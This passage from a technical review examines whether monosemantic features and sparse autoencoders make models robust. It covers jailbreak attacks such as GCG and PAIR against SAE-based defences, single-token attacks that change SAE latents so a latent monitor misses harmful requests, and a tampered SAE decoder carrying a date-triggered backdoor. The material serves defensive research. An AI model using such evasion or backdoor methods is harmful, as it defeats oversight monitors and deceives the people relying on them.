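In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers in two stages. They first trained the network on unlabelled photographs to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture. They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its activations, using labelled photographs.

They obtained monosemantic features in two ways. First, they applied a ReLU to the network's output during the unlabelled stage. Activations then can't be negative, so two features can't share a dimension by taking opposite signs, and each unit responds almost entirely to one class of image. Second, they trained an SAE on the activations of the unmodified network, with 256 latents active at a time. The table gives test accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet when some of the classifier's training labels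 were wrong.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Features trained with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The monosemantic features also did better on test photographs with added random noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. Keeping the features monosemantic while fine-tuning the whole network on only 10% of the labelled data raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the training examples was lower, so the network seems to have memorised less.

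A similar constraint helped a language model keep its safety training. Zhang and colleagues added ReLUs to the small set of weights that LoRA trains, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify the sentiment of short texts. They scored the safety of the model's answers, with lower scores meaning safer answers. The model scored 4.83 before fine-tuning, 7.90 after ordinary LoRA, and 3.53 after the constrained version. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two versions scored almost the same, 6.12 and 6.04.

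The noise and wrong labels in these tests were random, not chosen by an attacker. In the earlier example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the worst change moved a readout about ten times as far as a typical random change. A network could therefore tolerate all the noise in these experiments and still fail against a projected gradient descent attack.

The experiments also don't measure overlap. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues take the images that activate it and calculate the share that belong to the most common class. Rotating all the features together would change that score without changing the overlap between any of them. Sparse activations may explain the benefit, because they give a linear classifier fewer ways to fit wrong labels.

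Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. It compares two ways to use a single dimension when the task is to decide which of two features, x₁ or x₂, is larger. One stores only x₁. The other stores x₁ − x₂, like the earlier network with two features in one dimension. They measure how well each separates the two answers with

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations for the two answers and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. With correct labels, the shared dimension scores 10.2 and the dedicated one 6.2. Once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the dedicated dimension scores higher.

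But J depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling them all doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, which halves J, even though a linear classifier would do just as well. Dividing by the square root of σ₀σ₁ instead removes this dependence. The shared dimension then scores higher, by 2.8 to 1.6 with correct labels and by 0.88 to 0.65 with a quarter of them wrong, and it stays ahead at every noise level below 50%. That makes sense, because x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is larger. So the theorem doesn't explain why monosemantic features were more robust to wrong labels.

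### Separating an object from its background

Work on disentangled representations began well before the current interest in superposition. Early methods mostly used variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. These methods added terms to the loss to make each number vary independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe the results on real tasks such as image classification as unsatisfactory. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that a network can't learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data unless its designer builds in some assumption about what to separate.

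Some later image classifiers were designed to split their activations into two signals. The "causal" signal should describe the object that determines the label, and the "confounder" signal should describe everything else, such as background and lighting. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) compared four of these classifiers, published between 2020 and 2022, in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*. One of the four, CausalAdv, separates the signals using two projections whose outputs are always at right angles. Another, CaaM, learns a mask for the causal signal and uses the reverse of that mask for the confounder.

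Ness and colleagues trained each design on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a total of 12 networks. They attacked each network in seven ways, including projected gradient descent. They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation of the two signals; distance correlation is zero only if the signals are independent. Networks with better separation tended to lose fewer percentage points of accuracy under attack, with a correlation of −0.82 between separation and accuracy loss.

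However, a network with low accuracy has little accuracy to lose. CAMA, the design with the best separation, classified only 35.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 23.3% under attack, a loss of about 12 points. DICE lost about 40 points, from 79.3% to 39.7%, but was still much more accurate than CAMA under attack. Across the 12 networks, the correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.43 and not statistically significant.

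Two of the designs, CausalAdv and DICE, also used adversarial training, and they had the highest average accuracy under attack. Comparing them with each other removes some of the effect of that training. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv had a separation of 0.90 and DICE 0.20, but CausalAdv's accuracy under attack was only 1.4 points higher (23.7% versus 22.3%). Other differences between the two designs could account for that gain.

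These networks also separate concepts only coarsely. Even if they separated "dog" from "grass" perfectly, the features that make up a dog could still overlap with one another and with those of a cat.

### Putting an SAE in the way

Adding an SAE to a large language model takes much less compute than retraining the model to separate its concepts. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them and left the model's weights unchanged. The paper tested this on Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, with further tests on Qwen, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It reported that jailbreak success fell by up to a factor of five.

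Their main attack, GCG, builds a 20-token adversarial suffix. At each of 500 steps, it uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. The researchers adapted the attack to the defence by letting it compute gradients through the SAE. The table shows what share of about 218 harmful requests each model answered. The attack tuned the adapted suffixes on the model with the SAE in place and the ordinary suffixes on the model without it.

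| Model | No SAE, ordinary suffix | SAE, ordinary suffix | SAE, adapted suffix | SAE, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

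Adapting the attack matters a lot for some models. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE cuts the success rate of ordinary suffixes from 77.3% to 9.2%, but an adapted attack still succeeds 38.1% of the time. A defender who tested only ordinary suffixes would therefore overestimate the SAE's protection.

In the two Llama models, though, the adapted suffixes did worse than no suffix at all, and in Mistral they did no better, so they are a poor test of the defence. An attacker could use whichever option works best on each model, and against that attacker the SAE reduces success by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. This reduction is still worthwhile, but it is an upper limit on what the SAE achieves, because a better attack might succeed more often.

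The attack's optimisation may itself have failed. With the SAE in place, its loss ended 31% higher on Llama 3.1 8B and 62% higher on Gemma 2 9B, and successive gradients became much more alike, which the researchers interpret as stagnation. They attribute this to a narrower space of possible attacks. They rule out blocked gradients because the SAE is differentiable, but a latent that is switched off passes no gradient, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, and most latents are off for any given token.

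An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to settle this. The researchers tried one, BEAST, which builds a suffix by trying many continuations and keeping the best. Its success rate averaged 20.4% on the ordinary models and 9.8% when adapted to the models with SAEs. But the ordinary models answered 30.9% of the requests without any suffix, so BEAST was too weak to test the defence properly. Tripling the number of GCG steps didn't settle the question either, because all the success rates reported for that test are for suffixes tuned on one version of a model and used on the other.

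### Separated concepts or lost information?

An SAE could disrupt a jailbreak by separating the concepts, or simply by discarding whatever its directions don't capture. The clearest trend in the study fits both explanations. On Gemma 2 9B, ordinary suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 latents per token, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310. The study describes this as a dose–response relationship, but an SAE limited to 11 latents also discards more of the activation than one that can use 310. The trend also covers only suffixes that the attacker had not adapted to the SAE.

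A control could distinguish the two explanations, either by adding random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error or by inserting an SAE whose directions stay close to random, like those Korznikov and colleagues tested. If jailbreaks failed as often as they do with the original SAE, separating the concepts would explain little of the effect. Results from image models already give some reason to doubt that separation helps, since Stevinson and colleagues found that most adversarial examples still worked on CLIP after SAE reconstruction.

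Lost information should also make a model worse at ordinary work. The jailbreak study measured "utility" only by how often the model answered harmful requests without a suffix, which doesn't show whether it can still do anything useful. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the possible loss in performance. It inserted published SAEs into three models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of the problems without an SAE. With one, the median across 32 layers was 20.1%, and the results ranged from zero to 68.3% depending on the layer.

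The other two models did better, with medians of 66.2% for Gemma 3 4B and 63.7% for Qwen3 1.7B. The SAE for Llama came from the base version of the model, before its training to follow instructions, which may explain some of the damage, though the SAE for Qwen also came from a base version. The jailbreak study used different SAEs, so these figures don't directly measure how much ordinary ability its defence removed. But they show why the study needed to test for that loss, because a model that can no longer write a working program may also fail to write working harmful instructions, and a judge would then record a successful defence.

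The measured improvement also depends on how jailbreak success is judged. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% under one automatic judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% under another. A third method, which only checks for refusal phrases, showed no improvement.

### Using an SAE to choose a correction

A defender can avoid the loss of information by using the SAE only to design a correction. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, argue that superposition makes ordinary corrections clumsy, because pushing against one behaviour disturbs others that share its directions. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it:

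1. Run the model on the plain request, and on the request inside a jailbreak template.
2. Average each SAE latent over the tokens of the request itself, ignoring the template's own words, and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Keep the latents that shift consistently across many such pairs, and rank them by the size of the typical shift relative to its variation.
4. While the model is running, add the average shift of the top-ranked latents, multiplied by a chosen strength α.

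The method then adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the decoder computes Wz + b from latents z, and s lists the shifts to apply, the new activation is

h̃ = W(z + αs) + b + (h − Wz − b) = h + αWs.

Because the latents z cancel, the defence only adds one fixed vector to every activation. Once the defender has chosen that vector, the SAE doesn't have to run.

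Assogba and colleagues built the correction from 2,020 pairs that used five jailbreak templates. They tested it on four models against those templates, seven other jailbreaks, and an adaptive attack called PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt for up to 20 turns based on the target's answers. CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than the same kind of correction made directly from the activations, and the gap was larger for jailbreaks that were not used to build it. For a given gain in safety, CC-Delta preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and equally well in the other.

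The SAE does seem to help. When the researchers compared only matching tokens but used raw activations, stronger corrections no longer made the model safer. Selecting latents carelessly made the model safe but largely useless. Good results often took tens to hundreds of latents, so jailbreaks don't appear to work through one or two separable concepts.

The main drawback was that instruction-following got worse, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions, so the latents they shift may also be needed to follow harmless ones. A fixed vector applies the same change whether the request is for a recipe or a bomb.

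Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on perturbed activations, reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but it used about twice as much training data and gave no way to adjust the balance afterwards. PAIR uses only the model's answers. An attacker with the weights could include the fixed vector in the gradient calculation and run GCG, which would be a much harder test.

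### Latents that one word can change

Some defences have to read the latents while the model runs, for example to raise an alarm when a "weapons" latent is active. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to attack the latents instead of the model's answer, and let it change or add only one token. In Gemma 2 9B, one token could replace all but about 20–30% of the top latents. It could also nearly double the number of latents that a text shared with an unrelated text. When the attack targeted individual latents, it switched off about 90% of them.

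Even a harmless edit, replacing one word with a synonym, changed about 30% of the most active latents, though it never switched the individually chosen latents on or off.

Li and colleagues conclude that the latents are fragile while the model's own representation stays almost the same. Their evidence comes mostly from probes that detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request is harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues also read some of the model's summaries of the altered texts. These summaries sometimes changed but rarely mentioned the new token.

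This result is weaker than it sounds, because the SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't change unless the activations do. A probe measures a single direction and misses any change at right angles to it. Perhaps the activations moved a little in many directions and pushed many latents across their thresholds. Either way, an attacker could hide a harmful request from someone monitoring the latents while the model still understands it. CC-Delta is less exposed to this than a defence that suppresses latents only when they become active, because its correction doesn't depend on the latents at run time.

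### An SAE with a backdoor

Most people who use SAEs download them, and anyone who inserts a downloaded SAE into a model trusts whoever made it. Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered SAE can carry a backdoor even when the language model is untouched. They told the model to add a line printing "Hello World" to its solutions for 25 programming problems, and saved the answers. They then removed that instruction, inserted an SAE, and trained only its decoder until the model produced the same answers.

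On 139 new problems, the first version of the tampered SAE, which had no trigger, made the model add the line in a median of 92.4% of cases for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. A second version was meant to make the model add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. At one early layer of Gemma, this worked for both years on 98.6% of the problems, but the median across layers was only 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama. A reliable trigger therefore currently depends on finding the right layer.

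The encoder stays the same, so any given activation produces the same latents as in the original SAE. Someone who inspects which latents are active, or reads descriptions of them, would see nothing unusual. The altered decoder causes the harm by turning those latents into slightly different activations. Reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2% at the nine layers the researchers checked. The share of the model's predictive ability that the SAE preserves fell from 76.8% to 60.5% at one Qwen layer, but by less than one percentage point at every Gemma and Llama layer checked.

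Ahlers and colleagues suggest distributing SAEs with cryptographic signatures and testing the model and SAE together, using prompts with varied dates and formatting. They did not test how well these precautions work. In any case, a defence built on an SAE gives attackers one more component to compromise.

### The price of separation

A network that keeps its features at right angles has to drop some of them or become wider. Zhang and colleagues trained toy networks with 20 dimensions and 40 features to name the strongest feature in each input. A network without superposition stored only 20 features, so the strongest one was missing about half the time. The network with superposition did better on clean data, but the one without it did better when the inputs had random noise or 90% of the labels were wrong. Dropping features can also remove the backups that, according to Bereska and colleagues,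 help some networks resist attacks.

Widening the network avoids these losses but requires many more parameters. The SAE for Gemma 2 that Wilkinson and Anley studied has about 65,000 latents. Giving each latent its own dimension would make a layer of 2,304 dimensions about 28 times as wide, and a weight matrix between two such layers would have about 800 times as many entries. The true number of features may be smaller, since SAEs split some features into several latents. The benefit is also uncertain. A dimension for every class stopped attacks in the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues but barely helped their full-sized classifiers.

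Separating features by neuron can leave them less robust to noise and neuron loss than separating them by direction, which lets each feature use many neurons. Suppose that no activation can exceed 1 and that every neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A feature that uses a single neuron has a readout error of 0.1. If the network instead writes the feature at full strength to 100 neurons and averages them, the error falls to 0.01, and losing any one neuron lowers the readout by only 1%. The error falls because the total strength is greater. If the network split the original strength across the 100 neurons, so that the direction still had length 1, the error would remain 0.1.

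The averaged feature uses 100 neurons but only one direction, which leaves 99 directions at right angles to it. Other features can use these directions, and so the same neurons, without interfering, as long as they share each neuron's limited range. Every neuron would then be polysemantic. If each neuron could represent only one concept, every feature would need its own 100 neurons to get the same protection. Averaging helps because independent errors cancel, but an attacker can make the errors agree. Pushing every neuron by 0.1 the same way still moves the average by 0.1, the same amount as if the feature used a single neuron.
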